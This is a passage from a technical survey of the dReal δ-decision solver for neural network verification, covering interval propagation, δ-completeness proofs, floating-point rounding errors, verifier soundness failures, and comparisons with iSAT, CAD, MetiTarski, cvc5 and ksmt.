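Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, describe a run as a sequence of four kinds of step: prune, branch, backtrack and fail. In their example, the solver looks for a point where y = x and y = x², with x in [1.5, 2] and y in [1, 2]. It first branches to x in [1.7, 2]. There x² is at least 2.89 but y is at most 2, so the solver backtracks to [1.5, 1.7]. It prunes this interval to [1.5, 1.6] and then to nothing. No untried branch is left, so the search fails, which proves that no solution exists.

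When a query has several variables, the solver has to choose which one to split, and the choice can determine whether the query finishes. *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability* (2019) gives a two-variable example in which splitting on x ends the search in one step. According to the same paper, the computation ICP requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

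The method works only if the pruning operator behaves. Gao and colleagues state three conditions in 2012, here for a constraint g = 0:

1. Prune(B, g) is contained in B, so pruning never enlarges a box.
2. If Prune(B, g) is not empty, then 0 lies in ♯g(Prune(B, g)). In other words, whatever survives may contain a zero as far as interval arithmetic can determine.
3. Every point of B where g is zero also lies in Prune(B, g), so pruning loses no solution.

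The search can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Without the first, an operator can keep returning large boxes, and the search runs forever. Without the second, an operator may shrink [−1, 1] to the single point 1 for the constraint x² + 1 = 0. The search would then return δ-sat there, although the left side equals 2. Without the third, an operator can empty every box, so the search returns unsat for every problem.

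### The SAT solver on top

Branch-and-prune handles constraints that must all hold together. Most queries also contain "or", and for these dReal adds a SAT solver, a program that finds true/false assignments satisfying a Boolean formula. Suppose the claim about the small network is that its output always lies strictly between 0 and 1. The negation is

f(x) ≥ 1 or f(x) ≤ 0

dReal replaces the two constraints with the letters p and q and gives the SAT solver the formula "p or q". The SAT solver returns an assignment, for example one with p true. ICP then refutes p's constraint, f(x) ≥ 1, in the five passes above. Next the SAT solver sets q true, and ICP runs on f(x) ≤ 0, which is equivalent to tanh(x) ≤ tanh(x − 1). Each pass now raises the lower bound by 1 and lowers the upper bound by 1, so the box shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1], then to the point 0, and then to the empty set. No assignment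 remains, so the answer is unsat. If ICP had returned δ-sat for either constraint, the answer would have been δ-sat.

The SAT solver's work is exact, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the combined procedure, which they write DPLL⟨ICP⟩ after a classic SAT algorithm, is δ-complete whenever the ICP part is. However, the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the number of "or" clauses, and each one may need its own search through boxes. ReLU neurons lend themselves to such case splits because they have two straight pieces, whereas with tanh neurons the difficulty is in the ICP part.

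### Is the search δ-complete?

The 2012 theorem concerns a version of the algorithm with a different stopping rule, which returns δ-sat as soon as every side of a surviving box is shorter than a threshold ε. Gao and colleagues claim that for every δ there is an ε that makes this search δ-complete, if and only if the pruning operator satisfies the three conditions.

The unsat half of the proof holds. Suppose the search has emptied every box but the original formula has a solution a. The initial box contains a. Splitting a box that contains a leaves a in at least one of the parts, and by the third condition pruning never removes it. Some box therefore always contains a, which contradicts the assumption that every box is empty. This argument does not depend on δ or the width of the intervals, so a poor interval extension can slow the search but cannot produce a false unsat.

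The δ-sat half of the proof has a gap. The proof uses the modulus of continuity to choose ε so that g changes by less than δ within any box of that size. The second condition gives 0 ∈ ♯g(B), from which the proof concludes that |g(a)| < δ for every a in B. This would follow if g had a zero in B, but the computed interval ♯g(B) may be much wider than g's true range on B, so it can contain 0 even when g has no zero there.

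A very loose extension illustrates the gap. Suppose ♯g(B) is [−1000, 1000] for every box B. This is a valid extension for the running example because it contains all true values. An operator that never shrinks any box then satisfies all three conditions. The search on "f(x) ≥ 1" would keep splitting until the box was tiny, possibly next to x = −2, and return δ-sat. At x = −2 the value of f is 0.031, so the constraint fails by 0.969, far more than any sensible δ.

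Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) fix this with two changes in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, and credit Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle with pointing out the problem. The new stopping rule, used in the pseudocode above, checks the width of ♯g(B) rather than the size of B. If ♯g(B) contains 0 and has width at most δ, then every value in it lies between −δ and δ. Every point of B therefore satisfies the weakened constraint, so the δ-sat answer is correct without relying on the modulus of continuity.

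The second change ensures that the search stops. With the loose extension, the width would stay at 2000 and the splitting would go on forever. The 2013 paper therefore requires interval extensions to be δ-regular, which means that some constant c satisfies

width of ♯g(B) ≤ max(c · ‖B‖, δ)

for every box B, where ‖B‖ is the length of the longest side. The constant may depend on δ, so on a bounded domain the condition asks little more than that the interval's width falls to δ once the box is small enough. Natural extensions of tanh networks meet it. For the two-neuron example c = 2 works, since each tanh contributes at most the width of the box, and any box shorter than 0.0005 passes the test at δ = 0.001. Larger weights and more layers increase c, and the boxes have to shrink accordingly.

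The 2013 pseudocode also has a small slip. It splits when the width is greater than or equal to δ, but the definition allows the width to stay at exactly δ, and then the loop would never end. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) splits only when the value is greater than δ. It also adds the missing requirement to the definition of a good pruning operator. If a non-empty result of pruning is smaller than ε, all its points must satisfy the constraint weakened by some fixed multiple of ε. The loose operator fails this condition.

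The 2012 proof of the theorem's "only if" direction establishes less than the theorem states. For each condition, it constructs one operator that violates the condition and fails, but this does not show that every violating operator fails. For example, an operator that leaves one large box untouched even though it contains no solution violates the second condition, yet the search still gives the correct answer if the operator prunes the parts after the next split.

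How long the contractors run can decide which of the two correct answers a borderline query receives. With the threshold 0.925, if the loop keeps shrinking the box to the end, the box becomes empty and the answer is unsat at any δ. If the loop stops early under the one-tenth rule and δ is as large as 0.1, the search can end at a box such as [0.46, 0.5], where the computed interval for f is [0.892, 0.955]. This interval contains 0.925 and is narrower than δ, so the answer is δ-sat.

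### What dReal 4 implements

Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced the solver in *dReal* (2013). The early version combined opensmt for the Boolean part, RealPaver for ICP and CAPD for enclosing the solutions of differential equations. The current generation, dReal 4, takes its contractors from IBEX, solves linear programs with CLP, and uses NLopt, a local optimisation library, on queries that contain "for all". The dReal 4 README no longer lists CAPD as a prerequisite.

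The README lists a polytope contractor, which is off unless the user passes `--polytope`. A forward-backward contractor processes one constraint at a time, but two constraints can together exclude a region that neither excludes alone. IBEX's manual gives the example x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Either constraint alone can be satisfied at every x₁ in [−1, 1] by choosing a suitable x₂. Adding them gives 2x₁ ≤ 0, which removes half of the square. The polytope contractor finds such cuts by replacing the nonlinear constraints with linear ones that enclose them on the current box. It then solves two linear programs per variable to find that variable's smallest and largest feasible values.

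Another option, `--worklist-fixpoint`, changes how the solver repeats its contractors. A plain loop reruns every contractor whenever anything has changed. IBEX's manual describes the alternative for its own propagation routine, which keeps a list of contractors to run and puts one back on it only if the interval of one of its input variables has shrunk. This saves time when there are many constraints with few variables each, as in a formula with one equation per neuron. Other options set the number of parallel jobs and the truth value the SAT solver tries first for each constraint.

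The `--precision` option, which defaults to 0.001, affects what an answer means more than any other option. In slides on an earlier version, Zufferey (2016) labels it "Precision (δ)". It is easy to mistake for a bound on the size of the returned box. Kong and colleagues add to the confusion. Their pseudocode compares the function's value with δ, but they write in the accompanying text that the search stops when the box is narrower than δ.

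The two readings can differ greatly. For example, if the constraint is 0.0001 · (x − y) = 0 with x and y both in [0, 1], no contractor can shrink the box, since every x has a matching y. The left side lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001 everywhere, so every point satisfies the weakened equation at the default precision, and the value test correctly accepts the whole square. If the constraint is instead 1000 · (x − y) = 0, a box with sides of 0.001 may contain points where the left side is almost 1. A size test would accept that box, violating the definition of δ-sat. Under the value test, the search continues until the sides are at most 0.0000005.

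The sample query in the README is to find x, y and z in [0, 10] with sin(x) + cos(y) = z at precision 0.001. dReal returns a box whose sides measure about 0.00035, 0.00069 and 0.00044. Interval arithmetic on that box gives a range for sin(x) + cos(y) − z that is about 0.00088 wide. The sides of the box and this range are all narrower than 0.001, so the output is consistent with either reading of the precision.

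### State of maintenance

The dReal README gives 4.21.06.2 as the version to install, which suggests a June 2021 release. The Python Package Index still offered this release in October 2026. Its precompiled packages originally covered Python 3.6 to 3.9, and Linux packages for 3.10 and 3.11 came later. Users of newer Python versions have to compile from source. The installation scripts cover Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04 and macOS 11 to 13. They also pin IBEX to version 2.7.4, while the IBEX documentation is now at 2.9.

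The tool catalogue gitmoss.fyi marks dReal as "Not Maintained". The entry gives no reason and is weak evidence by itself, but the age of the release also suggests that dReal is unmaintained. This does not invalidate its earlier proofs, but anyone who wants to repeat a published verification has to reproduce an ageing software environment and cannot count on fixes for newly found bugs.

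## Rounding errors and how far an unsat answer can be trusted

An unsat from dReal is exact only if no pruning step removes a solution. Exact interval arithmetic guarantees this, but a processor rounds the result of almost every operation. If rounding makes an upper bound too small, even in the sixteenth digit, the solver can delete a box that contains a solution. The search behind an unsat is numerical throughout, so when an old dReal tutorial describes unsat as exact and free of numerical approximation, this is true only in the sense that δ plays no part in the answer.

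Even if the solver is correct, an unsat answer may also fail to hold for the deployed network, because the formula describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the network in a car or a drone computes with rounded ones.

### A false proof from ten additions

Most programs store real numbers in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. The fraction 1/10 has no finite binary expansion, so the computer stores the nearest available number, roughly 0.10000000000000000555.

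Consider a neuron with ten inputs between 0 and 1, each with weight 0.1, and ask whether its weighted sum can reach 1:

∃ x ∈ [0, 1]¹⁰ : 0.1·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + … + 0.1·x₁₀ ≥ 1

If ten inputs are each at most 1 and weighted by 0.1, their weighted sum reaches 1 when every input is 1. A program that bounds this sum from above adds 0.1 ten times in ordinary double precision and gets 0.9999999999999999. Since this is below 1, the program discards the box and wrongly returns unsat for the constraint that the sum is at least 1. A tolerance of δ = 0.001 would not prevent this error, because pruning uses the original constraint and δ matters only for a δ-sat answer.

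Outward rounding prevents the error. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic lets a program choose the direction in which the processor rounds, so a solver can round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The weight 0.1 becomes the interval between the two doubles on either side of it, approximately

[0.09999999999999999167, 0.10000000000000000556]

Adding the ten upper ends and rounding up each time gives 1.0000000000000007. Adding the ten lower ends and rounding down each time gives 0.9999999999999998. The true maximum, 1, lies between them, so the solver keeps the box. Rounding this way makes the interval slightly wider and sometimes requires a few more splits.

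### Enclosing exp and tanh

The rounding direction reliably controls basic operations such as addition and multiplication. But functions like exp are computed by small programs, and their results may fall on either side of the true value. As of glibc (2013), the C library of most Linux systems did not aim for correct rounding in its mathematical functions, apart from sqrt and a few others. An interval solver therefore needs its own guaranteed bounds for such functions.

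One way to get them is a series with a known remainder. For e^0.5, the first five terms are

1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5³/6 + 0.5⁴/24 = 1.6484375

The omitted terms sum to a positive number less than 2 · 0.5⁵/120 ≈ 0.00052, since e^0.5 is below 2. After outward rounding, e^0.5 lies in [1.64843, 1.64896]. The identity tanh(z) = 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1) then gives the interval [0.24483, 0.24499] for tanh(0.25). The more familiar form, (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), gives the wider interval [0.24478, 0.24504] because the exponential occurs twice. Using more terms narrows either interval until only the last digits are uncertain. On a whole interval [a, b], the solver needs only a lower bound for tanh(a) and an upper bound for tanh(b).

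### The chain behind an unsat

Outward rounding protects one link in a longer chain. A false unsat can enter at any of the following points.

| link | what has to hold | how a fault can produce a false unsat |
|---|---|---|
| translation of the network | the formula has the network's weights, layers and input box | the solver refutes a query about some other network |
| parser | 0.1 in the input file means exactly 1/10 | a weight shifts slightly |
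| SAT solver | the search covers every combination of "or" clauses | the solver skips a case that has a solution |
| interval library and contractors | every interval contains the true range | pruning removes a solution |
| compiler and processor | each bound keeps its rounding direction | an optimising compiler computes a sum once and uses it for both bounds |
| linear programming, if the user turns on the polytope contractor | the computed limits of each variable are safe | a limit that is slightly too tight cuts off a solution |

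The installation script for dReal 4 installs IBEX, CLP, the arithmetic library GMP, and the parsing tools bison and flex. Building dReal from source uses the system's default compiler unless the user specifies another, so two builds of the same release may produce different binaries.

Translating a problem into dReal's input is the easiest step to get wrong. The old tutorial, for example, prints an inequality whose right-hand side begins with −0.591, but the corresponding term in the input file is +0.591. dReal returned unsat for the file. Neither version has a solution, but the two sides are about 1.2 apart in the printed inequality and only about 0.005 apart in the file. Network weights can cause a similar error. A weight stored in 32-bit precision as 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a script that writes "0.1" into the formula describes a slightly different network. Writing out all the digits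 avoids this.

Bugs in the solvers themselves are not rare. Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, found 29 previously unknown critical bugs in seven mature SMT solvers by fuzzing them, which means running them on large numbers of automatically altered inputs.

While building dReal, Gao and colleagues encountered a bug in the C library shipped with Ubuntu 12.10. In upward rounding mode, the library computed sin(−2.437592) as more than 10^53. As an upper bound, that value would only make an interval useless, but as a lower bound it would delete every solution in the box. They do not name a query for which the bug caused a false unsat.

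### Proof logs

Unlike a δ-sat answer, which comes with a point that anyone can test, an unsat answer comes with nothing comparable, so Gao and colleagues turned the search into a proof. Each prune, branch or backtrack step becomes a small logical inference, and the proof starts from two types of statement. The first is that two intervals together cover a third, which a program can confirm by comparing endpoints. The second is that a constraint fails everywhere in some small box.

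A separate checker, much simpler than the solver, tests these statements with plain interval arithmetic. In the earlier example with y = x and y = x², the checker computes y − x² ∈ [−3, −0.89], which does not contain 0, and this confirms that the search could discard x in [1.7, 2]. If its arithmetic is too coarse to confirm a statement, it splits the box or lowers δ and asks the solver for a more detailed proof. This loop may never end, so a failed check does not show that the unsat answer was wrong.

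Gao and colleagues tried the method on Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. With a limit of five minutes per formula and δ = 0.001, dReal refuted 107 of 916 formulas, and the checker validated 72 of those 107. dReal took 1.7 seconds to refute one formula, but the proof had 2.1 million lines and took 204 seconds to check. Another proof had 6.3 million lines, and the checker did not finish it within its 300-second limit.

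The old version of dReal had a `--proof` option and came with the checker. Gao wrote in 2014 that decision procedures should always produce proofs that an interactive theorem prover can validate. The option list of dReal 4 has no proof option, so users of the current version must trust the solver or find another way to repeat the result.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Picid*, count only a handful of network verifiers that support proof production, each with its own format. Proofs are harder to produce for smooth networks. When every step is linear arithmetic, as in the pieces of a ReLU network, a checker can redo the work in exact fractions. But the tanh of a non-zero fraction is never a fraction, so a checker for tanh networks still needs enclosures of the kind shown above.

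### False proofs in other verifiers

Testing a verifier is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to a hard query. A reported proof may be wrong even if no other tool finds a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks to contain known counterexamples. They picked a point near the edge of the allowed input range and trained the network to misclassify it while classifying the points around it correctly. They kept only counterexamples that strong automated attacks failed to find. The benchmark has 26 small networks, some with sigmoid or tanh neurons, and 206 hidden counterexamples.

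Zhou and colleagues found that three well-known verifiers reported proofs for networks that had counterexamples. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of an image with its mean. Both relied on a library that assumed the patches never overlap or leave gaps, and that silently computed invalid bounds when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Outward rounding would not have caught it, because the error was in how the layer was modelled. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for all ten unverifiable instances of one tanh network. Its developers suspected its connection to the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. Zhou and colleagues did not test dReal.

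VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, has adopted the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that all the benchmark's instances in the competition are satisfiable, so any unsat answer probably indicates a bug. In 2026 a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Second place that year went to vibecheck, a verifier its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Tests with known answers are even more important for software written this way.

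*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, is mainly about rounding. Their solver, JET, runs a branch-and-prune search with outward rounding, much like dReal's, on a graphics processor (GPU). It splits only the network's inputs, because they determine every other value.

JET and dReal differ in how the search ends. At each surviving box, JET runs the network on the midpoint and returns sat if that point is a counterexample. It sets aside boxes narrower than 10⁻⁶ as undecided and returns "unknown" if any remain at the end. JET therefore never returns a δ-sat that might be spurious, but it may not reach a verdict.

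Outward rounding is difficult on GPUs because PyTorch, which many verifiers use, does not let programs control the rounding direction. The verifier PyRAT is therefore sound with respect to rounding on CPUs but not on GPUs.

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from VNN-COMP 2025 with 100 small ReLU networks, half of which have counterexamples. They ran nine of the instances, allowed five minutes for each, and switched off the attack routines that look for counterexamples before the proof search.

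| verifier | correct sat | correct unsat | wrong unsat | no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN (CPU) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| αβ-CROWN (GPU) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT (CPU and GPU alike) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT (CPU) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT (GPU) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| JET (CPU and GPU alike) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In the competition, with attacks switched on, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no mistakes on this benchmark. The attacks hid the weakness, because a verifier that finds a counterexample early stops before reaching the faulty part of its proof search.

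Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, which is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. PyRAT's CPU version, which rounds soundly, timed out on the two instances where its GPU version gave wrong answers, so the two versions' answers cannot be compared. JET gave no wrong answers, but this is also weak evidence because it never returned unsat, the only answer that unsound rounding can make wrong. The test also included no smooth networks, although the method extends in principle to sigmoid and tanh.

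They had meant to include IBEX, but it crashed with a segmentation fault. In a separate test on six equations with sines and cosines, three of the six values in Gurobi's solution fell outside the box IBEX had computed, by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Errors of this size are too small to matter for most engineering questions, but they can invalidate a proof that depends on an exact boundary.

### The network that runs

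If every part of the solver is correct, dReal can prove that the earlier example, tanh(x) − tanh(x − 1), stays below 0.925 on [−2, 2]. The network can still violate this bound when it runs in BFloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. At x = 0.5, tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46212 rounds to 0.46289 and tanh(−0.5) rounds to −0.46289. Their difference is 0.92578, which is above 0.925.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the total error in this example is below one millionth if the library's tanh is accurate to the last digit or two, so the property still holds. But higher precision is not enough for every property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation. Over the real numbers it always increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls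 from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. The sum |x| + 1 passes 16, where the spacing between 32-bit numbers doubles, and rounding makes the denominator grow by a third more than the numerator.

An attacker can enlarge such differences. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. For example, a single neuron can add 16,777,216 and 1 and then subtract 16,777,216. The result is 1 over the reals but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down. If the hardware subtracts before adding the 1, the result is 1 again. Szász and colleagues found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such attacks. They also proved that interval analysis does not guarantee bounds on the deployed network's output even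 when its bounds on the real-valued output are sound. Outward rounding inside dReal therefore cannot guarantee that an unsat answer holds for the deployed network.

An alternative is to verify the program code itself, including rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Tanh adds another difficulty because its exact floating-point result depends on the mathematical library. Giving the verifiers explicit code for such functions, including routines from CORE-MATH, a library with formally verified algorithms, made little difference.

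In earlier years, VNN-COMP's judges accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct, much as unsat and δ-sat can both be correct answers to one query. Under the new rule, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime computes the output. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that answered unsat. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so Ladner and colleagues concede that verdicts very close to a boundary still depend on the reference software.

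For an ordinary output bound, the practical remedy is a margin. Let N be the real-valued network and N̂ the deployed one, and suppose the solver proves N(x) ≤ c − γ for every x in the box. If rounding never changes the output by more than γ, then

N̂(x) ≤ N(x) + γ ≤ c

The engineer has to justify γ separately, either by an error analysis or by an explicit assumption, such as the one made about MATLAB's and dReal's arithmetic in the later example of a car steered by a tanh network. For a small controller in double precision, even γ = 10⁻⁶ is usually more than enough. A margin cannot be used when proving monotonicity, because neighbouring inputs may have nearly equal outputs, or when proving that a Lyapunov function decreases close to the equilibrium, where its rate of change goes to zero.

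## How other nonlinear solvers treat the same queries

When a condition leaves no room for a margin, a solver that works without a tolerance would be the natural replacement for dReal. Several programs come close, each for some formulas only. A small network is enough to compare them. For x in [0, 2], let

N(x) = σ(x) − x/4

which takes one sigmoid neuron and one ReLU neuron that passes x through. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so N never increases and its maximum is N(0) = 0.5. The comparison uses two queries, and both are false:

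main query: ∃ x ∈ [0, 2] : N(x) ≥ 0.6

tied query: ∃ x ∈ [0, 2] : N(x) > 0.5

dReal's contractors refute the main query in two passes. The first cuts [0, 2] to [0.405, 1.124], and in the second the bounds cross at 0.853 and 0.619. The tied query is another matter. N(x) falls short of 0.5 by about x³/48, which at x = 10⁻⁵ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, less than the spacing of double-precision numbers near 0.5. Interval arithmetic in double precision cannot see such a gap, so dReal ends with δ-sat and a point near 0, whatever δ the user picks.

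The answers below for the other solvers come from applying their methods by hand to these two queries, not from running the programs.

### iSAT: intervals inside the Boolean search

HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3 are successive implementations of one algorithm. Like dReal, it shrinks boxes by interval constraint propagation with outward rounding, but it merges the SAT solver and the interval search, which dReal keeps separate. Halving the range of x is therefore a decision, just like setting a Boolean variable to true. When a branch fails, the solver can learn a clause about interval bounds that also prunes other branches.

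iSAT accepts polynomials, exp, sin and similar functions over Boolean, integer and real variables. As the University of Freiburg's *isat3 manual* (2016) specifies, every variable needs a bounded range. Division is not available, so Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, wrote y = σ(x) as 1 = y · (1 + exp(−x)). The solver then breaks each formula into primitive constraints with one operation each, such as b = exp(a) and c = 1 + b.

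iSAT uses two thresholds to make its search stop. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) explain in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* that it discards a new bound if it improves the old one too little and does not split an interval below a minimal width. A box that iSAT can no longer tighten or split under these rules is a "candidate solution". Each primitive constraint has a solution somewhere in the box, but there may be no point that satisfies all of them. For example, with y = x and y = x + 0.001 on [0, 1] and both thresholds at 0.01, each propagation step would move a bound by only 0.001, so iSAT discards the new bound. The search ends with a small box as a candidate solution, although the two equations contradict each other.

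iSAT refutes the main query by propagation, as dReal does, and returns a candidate solution near x = 0 for the tied query. A δ-sat answer is somewhat stronger than a candidate solution, which the user has to inspect, because it limits how much each constraint can be violated.

### Exact answers for polynomials

George Collins's cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), from 1975, decides polynomial constraints exactly. It cuts space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, then tests one sample point per cell. It does not accept the sigmoid, so the user has to supply a polynomial that bounds σ from above. On [0, 2] one such bound is

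σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480

If the main query had a solution, then x⁵ − 10x³ − 48 ≥ 0 would hold at that point. This polynomial has three real roots, at about −2.79, −2 and 3.36, and none lies in [0, 2]. The cells to check are therefore {0}, (0, 2) and {2}. The samples 0, 1 and 2 give −48, −57 and −96, all negative, so the query is unsat. The tied query becomes x⁵ − 10x³ > 0, which requires x² > 10 for positive x, and it is also unsat. The polynomial bound equals σ exactly at x = 0, so it can settle a tie there.

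Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) is easy with one variable. With n variables, CAD eliminates them one at a time, and each elimination can square the number of polynomials and raise their degrees, so the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in n. If a formula has one variable per neuron, CAD becomes impractical beyond a handful of neurons.

The nlsat method, which Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura built into the solver Z3 in 2012, assigns values to the variables one at a time. When no value works for the next variable, it uses the algebra of CAD to compute a cell around the current assignment in which the same conflict occurs, and excludes that cell. It therefore doesn't have to construct all the cells in advance. When it returns "sat", it gives an exact solution, which may include algebraic numbers such as √2, and its "unsat" is also exact. It always terminates, but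 its worst-case running time is still doubly exponential.

MetiTarski, a theorem prover by Behzad Akbarpour and Lawrence Paulson, automates the step done by hand above. It has a library of upper and lower bounds for exp, ln, sin and other functions, derived from Taylor series and continued fractions. It substitutes these bounds into the claim and passes the resulting polynomial problem to a CAD-based solver. A MetiTarski proof corresponds to an exact unsat. MetiTarski has no sat result, and if a proof attempt fails, the claim may be false or the bounds may be too loose. It can prove ties when one of its bounds is exact at the point where the tie occurs. It works best with few variables because every proof goes through CAD.

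### Straight lines on demand

MathSAT and cvc5 use incremental linearization for formulas with products, exp and sin. On the main query, the solver first replaces exp(−x) with an unconstrained number e. It might then find x = 0.5, e = 0, y = 1, which satisfies the remaining constraints, y · (1 + e) = 1 and y ≥ 0.6 + x/4. Since exp(−0.5) is not 0, the solver adds a lemma, a linear fact that excludes this point. One such lemma comes from the tangent at x = 0, which gives e ≥ 1 − x and so requires e ≥ 0.5 at x = 0.5. A second tangent, at x = 1, gives e ≥ 0.367 · (2 − x) after rounding. These two tangents are enough to refute the main query, although the product y · e needs its own linear lemmas.

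The tied query holds only if e < (2 − x)/(2 + x) for some x. Close to 0 the right side is about 1 − x + x²/2, slightly above the tangent 1 − x, so the tangent does not rule out points just to the right of 0. More tangents rule out points further out, but no finite number rules out every point near 0. The solver therefore keeps refining until it gives up or hits the time limit.

An unsat result from this method is exact. Sat is harder to establish because a solution that involves exp is usually irrational, so the solver cannot write it down exactly. MathSAT can report sat when it shows that the formula holds for every value of exp within the bounds it has computed.

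ksmt also adds linear facts on demand, and for a broader class of functions. Brauße, Korovin and colleagues (2021), in *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints*, allow any computable function, the class that the δ-decision theorem covers. Their solver assigns rational values to the variables and checks the nonlinear constraints with exact real arithmetic. For the main query it might try x = 1, y = 0.9. This violates y ≤ σ(x), since σ(1) ≈ 0.731, so ksmt adds a linear clause that is false at this point and true at every real solution. One possibility is "x ≥ 1.2 or y ≤ 0.769", which is valid because σ increases and σ(1.2) < 0.769. Three more facts of this kind finish the job:

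- y ≤ 0.881
- x ≥ 0.7 or y ≤ 0.669
- x ≥ 0.3 or y ≤ 0.575

Together with y ≥ 0.6 + x/4, they exclude every point in the range. For the tied query, such a staircase would need infinitely many steps near 0.

Brauße and colleagues prove that ksmt terminates on bounded problems if, from some point on, every new clause excludes a whole ball of fixed radius ε around the failed assignment. Two failed assignments for the same constraint are then at least ε apart, and a bounded region can contain only finitely many points that far apart. For example, the rectangle [0, 2] × [0, 1] can contain at most 231 when ε = 0.1 and distance is the largest coordinate difference. But when a failed assignment lies very close to the curve, a ball of that size contains solutions, so no valid clause can exclude it. The variant δ-ksmt returns δ-sat for such an assignment, and Brauße and colleagues prove that it is δ-complete.

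In ksmt's original calculus, sat and unsat are both exact, but solutions must be rational. The neuron equation y = σ(x) has only one rational solution, x = 0, y = 1/2, so ksmt can almost never return sat on a formula with one equation per neuron. It can return sat if the same network is written as a single nested inequality over the inputs.

In the table, unsat is exact for every method, assuming a correct implementation.

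| method | functions | meaning of a positive answer | termination | tied query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | computable functions, including exp and sin | the δ-weakening has a solution | always, on bounded ranges | δ-sat, spurious |
| iSAT, iSAT3 | polynomials, exp, sin and others | a small box may contain a solution | through thresholds on progress and width | candidate solution, spurious |
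| CAD, nlsat | polynomials | exact solution | always, but doubly exponential at worst | unsat, with a polynomial bound from the user |
| MetiTarski | exp, ln, sin and others, through bounds | none | not guaranteed | proof, if a bound is exact at 0 |
| MathSAT, cvc5 | polynomials, exp, sin | exact, but hard to reach | not guaranteed | no answer |
| ksmt | computable functions | exact rational solution | not guaranteed | no answer with staircase clauses |
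| δ-ksmt | computable functions | the δ-weakening has a solution | always, on bounded ranges | δ-sat, spurious |

### Three neurons and a robot arm

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella used HySAT on a network with six inputs and three hidden sigmoid neurons. The network predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. All 141 training examples had outputs between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and they wanted to prove that the network's predictions stay near that range.

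Pulina and Tacchella replaced the sigmoid with a staircase of boxes of width p, so that HySAT had only linear constraints to handle. If no violation exists for the staircase, none exists for the network. If HySAT reported a violation, their program ran the real network at the midpoint of the reported box. When the violation was spurious, the program divided p by 1.1 and tried again.

The tightest range HySAT could prove was [−0.575, 0.575], 64% wider than the target, in about six seconds. For [−0.55, 0.55] it found a real violation. Proof time rose sharply as the step width p shrank. Proving the easy range [−0.65, 0.65] took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. With p = 0.005, the Boolean encoding of just three neurons had 443,400 clauses. ksmt avoids this growth by building steps only where a conflict occurs.

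Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples to retrain the network. They computed the correct output for each one with a simulator and added it to the training data. After two rounds they could prove the bound [−0.355, 0.355]. Adding random points instead gave wider ranges in the second round, between [−0.4, 0.4] and [−0.56, 0.56]. They warn that retraining can also make a previously provable bound unprovable.

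The property is modest. *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (decomposition.al, 2016) points out that a final step could clamp the output to the desired range, and that the arm's position follows from the joint angles by ordinary geometry.

### A neural controller for a cart and pole

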